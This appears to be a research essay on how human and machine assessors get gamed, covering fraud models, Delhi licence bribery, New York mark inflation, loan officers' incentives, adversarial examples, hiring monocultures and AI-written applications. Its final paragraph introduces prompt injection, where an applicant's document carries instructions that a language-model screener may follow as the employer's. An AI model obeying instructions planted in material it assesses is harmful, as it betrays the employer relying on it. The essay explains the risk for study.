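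A bank could catch more fraud by flagging more payments, but it would also refuse more honest customers' cards and have more alerts to investigate. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that a bank has few investigators, so they can check only a small share of alerts, and only those checks quickly label payments as fraudulent or genuine.

### Late and missing labels

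Most other labels arrive when a customer complains. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay on a real detection system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day. A thief may have had several more chances to use the card by the time the bank learns of its mistake.

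One way to cope with changing fraud tactics is to train two models and combine their scores. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that does this with a weight chosen by its operator. One model learns from older payments whose labels have had time to arrive, so its training data cover a broad range of payments but not the latest tactics. The other learns from alerts that investigators have just checked, which keeps it up to date but limits its training data to payments that already looked suspicious.

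A blocked payment may never be labeled as fraudulent or honest. If the customer doesn't call to ask why her card failed, the bank can't tell which it was. Suppose the bank blocks every payment to a certain kind of shop because most such payments were fraudulent, and later retrains its model on completed payments alone. The new data contain no fraud at those shops, so the model may start to approve the payments again. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary delay. Performance figures are out of date but otherwise sound if labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the model's decision or the true answer, but they are biased if the model's decisions determine which labels arrive.

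The remedy is to find out which payments in a random sample are fraudulent, either by investigating payments regardless of their score or by letting some suspicious ones through. The second method, which Hutton and colleagues also use, is expensive for a bank because it allows some thefts.

Insurers have more time than banks, since they can investigate a claim for weeks before paying, but their labels may be less accurate. A householder whose bicycle was stolen might falsely add a laptop to the claim, and the insurer may pay because a dispute would cost more than the laptop. It then records the claim as honest. If the insurer refuses and the householder gives up, that doesn't prove he lied.

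### How fraud moves when controls improve

Fraudsters adapt to models, and researchers treat this as a distinct problem. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls the gradual change in fraudsters' behaviour adversarial drift, and says methods are needed to distinguish it from sudden changes in the shopping platform. But banks rarely publish how fraud changed after they introduced a particular model. The best public evidence concerns simpler controls, such as chips in cards and passcodes sent to a customer's phone.

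Counterfeit card fraud in Britain has declined since 2008, a fall UK Finance attributes to chip cards. Criminals still use copied cards in countries that lack chip technology. Fraud with stolen card details, mostly online, has not followed the same trend.

| British card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Losses to remote purchases | £432.3m | £423.5m |
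| Cases of remote purchase fraud | 1.44m | 3.20m |
| Average loss per remote purchase case | £300 | £132 |

Banks introduced one-time passcodes to protect online purchases, and criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing them. UK Finance still credits the passcodes with reducing the average loss. Criminals now have to defraud more than twice as many cards to steal about the same amount. People also shop online more than they did in 2016, which would have raised the number of cases even if criminals' methods had not changed. As a share of total card spending, fraud fell by about a third over the period.

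Fraudsters also respond by persuading the account holder to make the payment herself. British losses to such scams, called authorised push payment fraud, rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million. Scams that divert a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor, fell from over half of these losses in 2020 to just under a quarter. Banks can now check whether the name on an account matches the intended payee, which helps against diverted payments. The check does little against an investment scam, where the victim sends money to the person she meant to pay. Losses to fake investments, purchases, romances and advance fees rose by 35% in 2025. Some of that increase comes from older fraud, because victims may take years to realise that an investment was fake.

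The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank report that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments (EBA, 2025). European law generally requires two proofs of identity for electronic payments, such as a password and a phone. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't apply. Criminals increasingly target exempt payments or get the customer to approve the payment. Manipulation of the payer is now the main type of credit transfer fraud in nearly all the reporting countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

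In these scams the criminal has to deceive the customer. He no longer has to make payments on a stolen card look like an honest customer's, because the bank's model is assessing a real customer on her own phone. More recently, criminals in Ireland appear to be going after larger sums, as losses there rose by 27% in 2025 to €179 million while the number of fraudulent payments hardly changed.

### Subjects with no claim to an explanation

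Spammers and card thieves differ from loan applicants in ways that change what an assessor owes them. A borrower who deserves a loan has good reason to want to know what the lender is looking for, and what she spends to meet a strict rule is a social burden, while a thief's expenses are not. The only improvement a published rule could encourage in a thief is giving up theft. Even people who want lenders to publish their rules mostly accept that banks and mail providers should keep their filters secret.

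Secrecy may protect spam filters and fraud models less than is commonly assumed. A borrower applies for credit a few times a year under her own name, while a spammer can send thousands of messages under disposable names and learn from which ones arrive. Secrecy also affects honest people, such as a small business whose invoices land in the spam folder or a traveller whose card stops working abroad. An explanation would help them, but a provider can't easily give them one without also giving it to spammers.

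The operators' secrecy also leaves outsiders with poor evidence of how exploitable these systems are. Banks and mail providers know far more than they publish, and much of the published information comes from trade bodies and companies that sell protection. Even the operators can't count the fraud and spam that nobody notices. Some customers rarely read their card statements, so a small theft may stay in the bank's records as a legitimate purchase and be used to train the next model. The figure of 70p in every £1 is uncertain because the total for stolen money leaves out unreported fraud, and the total for prevented fraud depends on the banks' judgement of payments that never went through.

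## Comparative evidence: how human assessors are gamed

The fact that criminals can easily fool a fraud model counts against machines in particular only if people doing the same job are harder to fool. According to the precedent claim, people game human judgement too, but comparing the two requires evidence of how often these attempts succeed and how much effort, money and risk they involve.

A human assessor can make a wrong decision because the applicant misled her, because someone bribed or pressured her, or because she bent the decision for her own reasons. Applicants can also mislead a model, but they can't bribe it and it doesn't earn bonuses, so replacing a person with a model removes bribery and favouritism from the decision itself. They may return at an earlier stage, as they did with the European loan officers who re-entered customers' debts and incomes until the computer approved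 their loans.

### Interviews and first impressions

Psychologists use the term "impression management" for a job candidate's efforts to control how she comes across. These efforts range from wearing a suit to faking, such as claiming to have led a project she only worked on. Interviewers rely on proxies such as confidence and fluent answers, and candidates can rehearse both.

A rise in interview ratings does not by itself show that such tactics cause bad hires. Suppose an employer randomly selects 50 of 100 candidates for coaching that teaches nothing about the job. Interviewers then recommend 30 of the coached candidates and 20 of the others, so the coaching has produced ten extra offers. But if it helped able people who would otherwise have been too nervous to interview well, it has prevented mistakes by the interviewers. To find out, the employer has to compare how the two groups perform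 once hired.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes a researcher who says that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one with a human credit checker. This is plausible, but the quotation includes no figures, and people who dress carefully might also be more careful with money.

An assessor who seems to have been fooled may have gone along with the deception. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, cite a study in which Garmaise found that senior loan officers were more likely to let borrowers misrepresent themselves. An officer might miss a false statement because the borrower is convincing, or ignore it because she wants to make the loan.

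None of this gives a rate that we could compare with a spam filter's. The British payment scams described earlier are better evidence, because they suggest that for some kinds of theft, fooling the customer had become easier than getting past the bank's controls. But those customers had no training, and most professional assessors have at least some.

### Buying a driving licence in Delhi

Bribery is easier to measure if researchers can check the decision against the facts. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues followed 822 people who wanted a driving licence in Delhi (*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, 2006). The law required them to get a temporary licence, wait 30 days and pass a road test.

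The researchers randomly divided the applicants into three groups. They offered the first group a bonus of 2,000 rupees, about a third of a typical participant's monthly pay, for getting the permanent licence within 31 days of the temporary one. They offered the second up to 15 free driving lessons. The third, a comparison group, got neither. When people came back with their licences, a driving school gave them a surprise driving test, and its testers didn't know who was in which group. The testers began by asking each person to identify the accelerator, the brake and the clutch and to describe the gears. Anyone who couldn't do this failed without going on the road.

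In the comparison group, 61% of licence holders failed in this way, as did 69% of those in the bonus group but only 11% of those offered lessons. The difference between 61% and 69% could be chance, but the bonus clearly produced more licences. Among people who tried to get one, the bonus group was 17 percentage points more likely to succeed than the comparison group. Being able to drive helped much less. In the working paper, the lesson group had no statistically reliable advantage over the comparison group, although *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), the published version, reports in its abstract that the lesson group did get licences more often.

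Most successful applicants hired an agent, a private go-between who guided them through the process. Only 12% of the agents' clients took the official road test, compared with nearly all of those who never used an agent. Bertrand and colleagues found no applicants who bribed officials directly, and inferred that the agents paid the bribes for them. Licence holders in the comparison group spent an average of 1,127 rupees, which was 677 rupees more than the official fees and about a fifth of an employed participant's monthly pay.

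Good drivers also had a reason to pay agents. About 35% of the people who started by taking the official test failed, and good drivers failed as often as bad ones. The researchers suspect that officials failed people arbitrarily to send them to the agents. Good drivers in Delhi who paid got only the licence they already deserved. A lender that raises its cut-off to offset gaming also burdens qualified people, but it makes fewer mistakes as a result.

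The researchers then sent actors to the agents with different stories. Agents told every actor who said he had no time to learn to drive that they could get him a licence at the usual price. They were much more likely to turn away an actor without proof of age or address, and almost none could get round the 30-day wait. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials could bend only the rules that their supervisors could not check. A supervisor can look at a birth certificate or a date on file, but can't tell from the file whether someone can drive.

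Paying an agent shows how exploitable a human assessor can be, though it isn't gaming in the narrow sense, because it changes neither the applicant's driving nor any proxy for it. The study covers one city in 2004 and 2005, where hiring an agent was the normal way to get a licence, so it isn't evidence of how exploitable examiners usually are.

### Teachers and the pass mark

An assessor who already wants someone to pass doesn't need to be bribed. High-school students in New York must pass state exams called the Regents to graduate. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues used New York City records from a period when the main cut-offs were 55 and 65 out of 100 and teachers usually marked the papers of students at their own school.

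Dee and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores in core subjects that would otherwise have fallen just short of a cut-off. These inflated scores made up about 6% of all the tests. Students could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw points into the final score. Dee and colleagues also allowed for one innocent explanation for bunching, which is that the charts produce some final scores unusually often.

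A rule meant to make marking more accurate gave teachers an opportunity to manipulate scores. Schools had to re-mark every maths or science paper that scored between 60 and 64, with different teachers rating the written answers. Teachers therefore always took a second look at the papers where one or two points mattered most.

Teachers raised marks in every school, but far more often in some than in others. At a school at the 10th percentile, they raised 24% of the scores just below a cut-off, compared with almost 60% at the 90th. The researchers found that neither performance pay nor the system for rating schools explained the practice. They concluded that altruism was an important motive, as teachers tried to spare students the consequences of failing.

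Raising a student's mark out of kindness made the student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate. But it also made the student about 10 points less likely to take the courses and exams for a more advanced diploma, probably because some students moved on without learning the basics.

These students hadn't done anything to get the better mark, and most presumably never knew about it. A family could have exploited the practice only by finding out which schools were generous and choosing one.

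### Loan officers paid by volume

Employers sometimes give assessors a motive to distort their decisions. In 2005 a large American bank switched about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from fixed salaries to pay based on how much they lent. Agarwal and Ben-David examined more than 30,000 applications from the two years around the change. The new pay scheme raised the approval rate by 31% and the average loan size by 15%. It also raised the share of loans that defaulted within a year by 1.2 percentage points, an increase of 28%.

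The bank chose officers for the new scheme according to which of its two old personnel systems held their records, not at random. Before the change, however, both groups received similar applications and made similar decisions, so the pay probably caused the difference.

Officers at this bank interviewed applicants and gave each an internal risk rating, so they had much more discretion than the European officers who could only enter data. When they were paid by loan volume, the ratings they gave improved by about 0.3 standard deviations while defaults went up. They were also more likely to approve a loan in the second half of the month, when each additional loan added more to their bonus. A weak applicant who knew this could have improved their chances by applying later in the month.

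Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, found similar inflation in an experiment where they set the loan officers' pay. Experienced Indian loan officers made over 14,000 decisions on real applications from a bank's files. When paid by volume, they rated the loans up to 0.3 standard deviations safer, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. The officers were reading files, so no applicant could have influenced them in person. Cole and colleagues think the officers convinced themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were good.

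Paying loan officers for loans that performed and penalising them for defaults made them examine applications more carefully. But when the researchers delayed the payment by three months, measures of that effort fell by 5% to 14%. A real loan can take much longer than three months to fail, so a bank that waits for the results before paying its officers may lose more of that effort.

### Rotation, review and outside markers

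New York ended the inflation of marks in two steps. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring papers just below the cut-offs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the papers at a few central locations, and the manipulation disappeared. Neither step required a different exam or more scrupulous teachers. The reform hurt students who would have graduated only because a teacher raised their mark.

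In lending, an officer may also hide bad news about a customer she has looked after for years, because the news reflects badly on her. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina where officers managed company loans and rated each borrower's risk monthly, from 1 (safest) to 5 (riskiest). The bank's policy was to give each company a new officer after about three years.

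At the end of an officer's second year with a company, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, once the researchers had accounted for other banks' ratings of the same companies. By the end of the third year, when a successor might soon read the file, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The ratings became informative again even when the officer kept the company, so the threat of a successor was enough. Officers had good reason to fear a successor, because bad news that a successor exposed did two to four times as much damage to an officer's career as bad news she reported herself.

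Another remedy is to require a second opinion from someone with the opposite incentive. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, analysed 76,372 mortgage applications at a European bank that paid its loan officers by volume. The bank's risk managers earned a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults. Officers could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones also needed a risk manager's approval. Berg estimates that this review cut the default rate by more than half.

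The effect is visible in the bank's figures after May 2009 for loans of 90% to 100% of the property's value. Borrowers with a rating of 5 needed no review, and 4.36% of them defaulted. Borrowers with a rating of 6 were rated as riskier, but a risk manager had reviewed them, and only 2.54% defaulted. Some officers may have altered an application to avoid the review, but Berg's results were similar when he used the figures they had first entered.

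The review probably led the bank to refuse some applicants who would have repaid. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. Suppose 5 of every 100 applicants would default, and refusing 20 applicants halves the default rate to 2.5%. Two of the 80 approved borrowers then default, so the 20 refused applicants include three who would have defaulted and 17 who would have repaid. Whether the bank benefits depends on how much more a default costs it than a lost customer.

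Berg's result is also a small point in favour of human judgement. The risk managers he studied never met the borrowers, yet they found bad loans that had passed the bank's statistical rating, although he cites research in which people generally predict worse than statistical models.

### Comparing people with machines

None of these studies had applicants try to fool both a person and a machine making the same decision, so the comparison between the two has to rest on how each works and on evidence from different settings.

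The Argentine bank comes closest, because it also gave each company a computer rating, based on repayment history and financial statements, that left no room for the officer's judgement. Hertzberg and colleagues found no systematic change in this rating as rotation approached, so it was not affected by officers' wish to protect their careers. But a consistent rating can still be easy to game. A company may improve its computer rating by making its finances look better than they are, whereas an officer who knows the managers can decide whether to trust the accounts.

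**Cost per attempt** varies widely for both human and algorithmic assessors. A spammer can try a filter thousands of times for very little, but someone who wants to raise a credit score may have to borrow money to clear a card. A licence in Delhi cost about a week's pay. The main advantage of human assessors is that repeated attempts are slow and conspicuous. A job candidate can't return the next day under another name with a slightly different life story. But much of this protection comes from the procedure, and an organisation could keep it after automating the decision. Delhi made people wait seven days to retake a failed road test, and an online lender could impose a similar wait.

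Machines look worse than human assessors in **how far a successful trick can spread**. Suppose one office has 1,000 clerks, each with a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Another office uses a single model, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets anyone through. On average, 5% of decisions are open to exploitation in both offices. But the share will almost certainly be between 3% and 7% in the office with the clerks, and either zero or 100% in the office with the model. An organisation that can absorb steady losses but not a sudden large one should prefer the clerks.

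That calculation depends on the clerks being independent, and real clerks often aren't. Teachers in every New York school raised marks because they worked under the same rules and felt the same sympathy. In Delhi, agents spared applicants from having to find a corrupt official themselves. Human weaknesses can spread through a whole system, although they seldom make every decision go the same way.

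**Detection** is easier with a machine in one respect, because its operator can store every attempt and rerun an old case with one detail changed to see whether the decision changes. An interviewer who sees a candidate again is influenced by the first meeting. Cole and colleagues got round this by having loan officers assess the same files under different pay schemes, but few employers could do that routinely. Checking whether decisions were right is equally hard for human and machine assessors. Only an independent driving test revealed how badly the Delhi drivers drove, and a bank has to wait for defaults whether an officer or a model approved the loans.

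It isn't clear whether gaming is easier to fix when people make the decisions or when algorithms do. An engineer can correct a model once and change every later decision, while officers have to be rotated indefinitely because their ratings become less informative again in each new relationship. Yet New York fixed the marking in all its schools with two orders, and search engines have revised their formulas for decades without getting rid of spam. The difference may depend more on the motives of the people distorting the decisions than on whether a person or an algorithm decides. Teachers were bending marks out of sympathy, and few would have tried very hard to keep doing it, but a spammer whose income depends on getting past a filter will look for another way through. Dee and colleagues' records end in 2013, which is too soon to know whether markers later found a way round the reform.

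### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and colleagues make an argument about transparency that resembles the precedent claim. They argue that nobody can say exactly why a person reached a decision, which is the same complaint critics make about complex models. A judge or a lender can give reasons, but people are often wrong about what influenced them and invent a justification afterwards. The Indian loan officers who came to believe in the loans they were paid to approve may be an example.

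Zerilli and colleagues object to requiring an explanation of a machine's inner workings when a person making the same decision would only have to give ordinary reasons, such as that the applicant already owes too much. They don't object to giving people a right to an explanation of the machine's decision. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords said it was unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues think such a rule could keep more accurate systems out of law, medicine and finance, where human decision-makers couldn't meet it.

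Zerilli and colleagues can appeal to a general fact about people, that nobody has full access to the causes of their own decisions. A parallel argument about exploitability would say that society lets people decide even though they are easy to exploit, so it should accept machines that are no easier to exploit. That comparison is harder to establish because exploitability varies much more. The examiners in Delhi let through most of the people they should have stopped, while New York's outside markers showed no sign of manipulation in 2012. A machine could be far harder to exploit than the Delhi examiners and still far easier to exploit than the New York markers.

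The institutions in these studies took steps to make their human assessors harder to exploit. New York stopped letting schools mark their own students' exams, and the bank in Berg's study stopped letting loan officers approve risky mortgages alone. Treating a model the same way would mean adding similar checks, perhaps by having someone with no stake in lending volume test it with altered applications.

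In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that even if human and AI decisions are equally opaque, it does not follow that they should be treated the same. Hill describes the hidden processes behind human decisions as stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, whereas AI systems change quickly, vary widely and may discriminate in new, less visible ways. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a double standard of transparency in certain situations.

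Hill's objection has some force when applied to exploitability. A bank knows what a bribe looks like and can rotate its staff to discourage bribery, but it may not be able to guess which change to an application will fool a new model. A model could therefore deserve closer scrutiny even if people fooled it no more often than they fool a loan officer. But familiar weaknesses can still be serious, as the figures from Delhi show. People are also less uniform than Hill suggests, since some New York schools raised marginal marks more than twice as often as others.

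Zerilli and colleagues add that machine bias is often easier to correct than human prejudice, because an engineer can retrain a model on more representative data, while a prejudiced person may ignore contrary evidence. This argument applies poorly to gaming, because spammers react when a model is corrected.

Cofone and Strandburg observe in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, a working draft, that decision-makers cite the threat of gaming as a reason to keep criteria secret in much the same way whether people or programs apply them. By the same reasoning, a tax office that must justify hiding its audit formula should also have to justify hiding the checklist its inspectors use.

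A lender could test whether its loan officers or its model are easier to mislead. It could take old applications whose outcomes it knows, have people alter them as a hopeful applicant might, and give both versions to the officers and the model. It would then count the wrong approvals each alteration produced and estimate the money and effort a real applicant would have needed to make it. To learn about bribery and favouritism, the lender would have to watch its officers at work, with their usual pay and real customers.

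## Tests and field data on machine-learned and language-model assessors

A lender that had people alter old applications would learn how well its model handles the tricks people can think of. Trained models can also fail in ways that have no obvious counterpart in the window tax or the Delhi driving test, and these failures are the best evidence against the precedent claim. Someone who thinks that machine exploitability is new can point out that models make mistakes no person would make, that many institutions rely on the same model, that generative AI has made gaming very easy, and that a language model may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to assess.

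### Mistakes that no person would make

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually with the help of an algorithm, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard cases are photographs. A picture still looks like a bunch of bananas to everyone who sees it, but a change too faint to notice makes the model classify it as a crocodile. In symbols, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* to an image *x* such that

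$$f(x + \delta) = t, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *t* is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and *ε* limits the size of the change.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because a model adds up so many of them. Suppose a model scores an image by a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, where each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the score by only 0.01. But if an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens the rest by 0.01, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That is 100 times the effect of changing the single pixel, yet the picture looks the same. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites work that found this weakness in simple methods too, such as logistic regression and decision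 trees.

This differs from gaming a sensible but imperfect proxy. A low card balance tends to go with repayment, and a loan officer who read the file of the applicant with the helpful brother would probably make the same mistake as the model. Nobody chose the faint pattern in the photograph as a proxy, and no person would think it relevant, so a human reviewer who only checks whether the input looks normal offers little protection. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) gives the example of a car that misreads a traffic sign because of a change people wouldn't notice.

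One reply is that people suffer from illusions too, so the difference is one of degree. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested this. The researchers adapted several vision models to imitate the first stages of human sight, then altered images to fool them. When people had only a limited time to look at the images, the changes influenced what they thought they saw.

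Swaying people who are in a hurry is a much weaker effect than what an attacker can do to a model. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that in a proper human equivalent, a small change to any picture would have to make people see any chosen object in it, such as a crocodile in a picture of bananas. The paper calls this exceedingly unlikely, though it concedes that nobody knows for certain. On present evidence, the reply that people can be fooled in the same way fails for images.

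This sensitivity to small changes matters less for most of the decisions above. If the model in the example had ten inputs instead of 10,000, the same small changes would move the score by only 0.001. An applicant who fills in her income, debts and age has to change at least one of them substantially, which is ordinary gaming. An insurer that uses a model to assess photographs of damaged cars is more exposed, because each photograph gives the model many inputs. These studies are several years old, so they show that models can make this kind of mistake but not how often current models do.

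### Many employers, one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank job applicants. Many of them buy from the same few vendors, a situation researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*. The worry is that a trick for gaming one employer's algorithm will work on all the others.

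Bommasani and colleagues obtained one vendor's records for December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had processed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. It then recommends applicants whose gameplay the model scores above a threshold.

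Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If ten employers each independently rejected half their applicants, about one person in 1,000 would be rejected by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate. They found that more people were rejected for every position than expected by chance, regardless of how many positions they applied to.

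They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections there were consistent with companies deciding independently. The comparison is limited because those researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, and even ten interviewers who had never met would tend to turn down the same weak candidates. The excess at pymetrics probably reflects both real differences between people and errors that its models share, and the records aren't enough to separate the two.

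These results also don't show anyone gaming the system. But if rejections are correlated across firms, recommendations are too, and an applicant who learned to play the assessment games like a bank's employees might benefit at several firms. pymetrics reuses each person's results for 330 days, so one good performance counts at every employer that uses it during that time. The same policy stops applicants from practising on one employer's test before applying to the next, which employers running separate tests would find hard to prevent.

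The models also differed, so a style of play that passed one could easily have failed another. When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52. Only 42 models were used by more than one company.

The damage from a shared weakness depends on whether the assessors have a fixed number of places. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the common objection that, under monoculture, a candidate rejected by one firm is rejected by all. If each firm hires the best candidate still available, a later firm may hire someone an earlier one rejected. The paper accepts that this reply fails where every firm applies the same fixed threshold. If three firms use the same ranking and hire one person each, an applicant who games her way from tenth place to first gets one job, and the candidate who was third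 loses one. Three lenders with the same cut-off are more exposed, because she can borrow from all of them.

A shared algorithm can lead to worse hiring even if nobody games it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that firms using the same algorithm may hire weaker applicants than they would if each used its own, less accurate method. An error in a shared ranking affects every firm that uses it, while separate methods make different errors.

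Medicare's formula, Colombia's poverty index and American credit scores all let one trick work on a great many decisions, so there is a strong case that machine-learned and language-model assessors differ only in degree here. But shared rules now reach decisions such as hiring, which different people used to make separately, and the same few language models can screen job applications, essays and manuscripts.

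### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Employers read cover letters partly for their content and partly as a sign of effort, because an applicant who tailors a letter to the job is more likely to want the job and be able to do it. Language models can now write such letters in seconds.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how written proposals changed after the release of ChatGPT on Freelancer.com, where employers post short tasks and workers send a price and a proposal. They used data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded how well each proposal addressed the job, from 0 to 18, and they checked a small sample of the grades against human readers. The average grade rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT's release to 7.5 after March 2024.

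Better proposals then helped workers less. Before ChatGPT, on jobs that paid $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation above the average improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the price by about $26. After March 2024, it helped as much as lowering the price by about $15.

Employers had good reason to give the proposals less weight. Before ChatGPT, a worker who spent longer than usual on a proposal got a higher grade for it, and workers who took longer were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher grades had taken less time. In the later period, the grade no longer predicted whether the person hired would do the job well.

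Galdin and Silbert also estimated a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, and nobody has observed changes of this size. The $15 shows that employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024.

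In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the April 2023 launch of the site's AI tool, using 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Workers needed a certain level of membership to use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in each letter matched those in the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic benefited most from access to the tool.

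After the launch, tailoring predicted callbacks much less strongly, as the table shows. A callback on this site means that the employer starts a private chat with the worker.

| Group | Fall in the link between tailoring and callbacks |
|---|---|
| All letters | 52% |
| Letters written with the tool | 70% |
| Letters written without it | 36% |
| Employers who had hired before the launch | 51% |
| Employers who had not | 28% |

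The decline appeared within a month. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before, so the site's tool may not have caused all of it. Workers who wrote their own letters also lost much of the benefit, because employers couldn't tell which letters had taken effort.

Employers turned to evidence that is harder to fake, and the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation on the site grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages. These findings may still be consistent with the simulation, since employers could fill as many jobs as before with less suitable people. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can see about a worker apart from the proposal, including reputation, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for workers without reviews to get started.

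In an experiment reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright compared evaluators' judgements of candidates' expertise with the known facts. When the candidates could use generative AI, the evaluators lost information equivalent to a 4% to 9% increase in screening errors, and their demand for costlier evidence such as background checks rose by 6% to 9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

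A lender can raise its standards when applicants pad their scores, but employers can't fix this problem that way. Writing a well-tailored letter now takes almost no effort, so an employer who asks for more tailoring will get it from everyone.

People paid for help with their letters long before ChatGPT, so this difference is one of degree, though a very large one. It applies to both human and machine assessors. The employers on Freelancer.com were people, and their judgement became less reliable when letters became easy to write, just as machine-written spam can fool a person as well as a filter. These studies give employers a reason to rely less on letters, whether a person or a machine reads them.

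### Screeners that favour machine-written text

Experienced employers on Freelancer.com quickly began giving less weight to tailored letters. A model keeps scoring letters the same way until someone changes it, and several widely used models give higher scores to machine-written text.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common, had language models produce alternative versions, and used the same models as screeners. After controlling for content quality, they report that major models showed a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of their own text over human writing. Results were mixed when both versions came from language models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants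 who wrote their own CVs.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, asked what happens when every applicant uses AI. They had 11 models write letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the results from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, while letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that can run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below it. When the scoring models also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12.

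Pagan and colleagues tested whether this could change who gets an interview. They ranked the 50 candidates by CV alone, then assigned letters from one model to the top 25 and letters from another to the bottom 25. Even when everyone's letter came from the same model, about two of the top 25 dropped out of the top half. In the worst pairing of models, about two more did. An applicant with a strong CV could therefore lose an interview because she used a free model, but most would not.

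The screeners weighted similarity to the job advertisement nearly three times as heavily as readability, the next most important feature of a letter. The employers on Freelancer.com had learned to discount much the same thing. The comparison is loose, because the two studies measure similarity differently and a well-qualified candidate's letter may resemble the advertisement for good reasons. Still, it suggests a risk that AI-written applications could regain their lost value if an employer replaces readers who have learned to distrust polished letters with a model that still rewards them.

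Choosing a writing tool to suit the screener meets the definition of gaming. The applicant would have to know which model the employer uses. Pagan and colleagues consider the risk modest because each update changes which writing the models rate highly. Employers can also reduce the bias, which Xu and colleagues cut by 17% to 63% by telling the screener to ignore where a CV came from, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

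Human readers have tastes in prose too, so this could again be a difference of degree. Pagan and colleagues did not have people score the same letters, and they say their results don't imply that AI screening is worse than human screening overall. When the CV is included, the effects are small enough that human readers could easily be just as arbitrary.

### Text that a model may obey

A scoring formula takes an applicant's income as a number, and the number she enters can't change the weight the formula gives it. A language model receives both the employer's instructions and the applicant's documents as text, so it may follow an instruction in a document as if the employer had written it.

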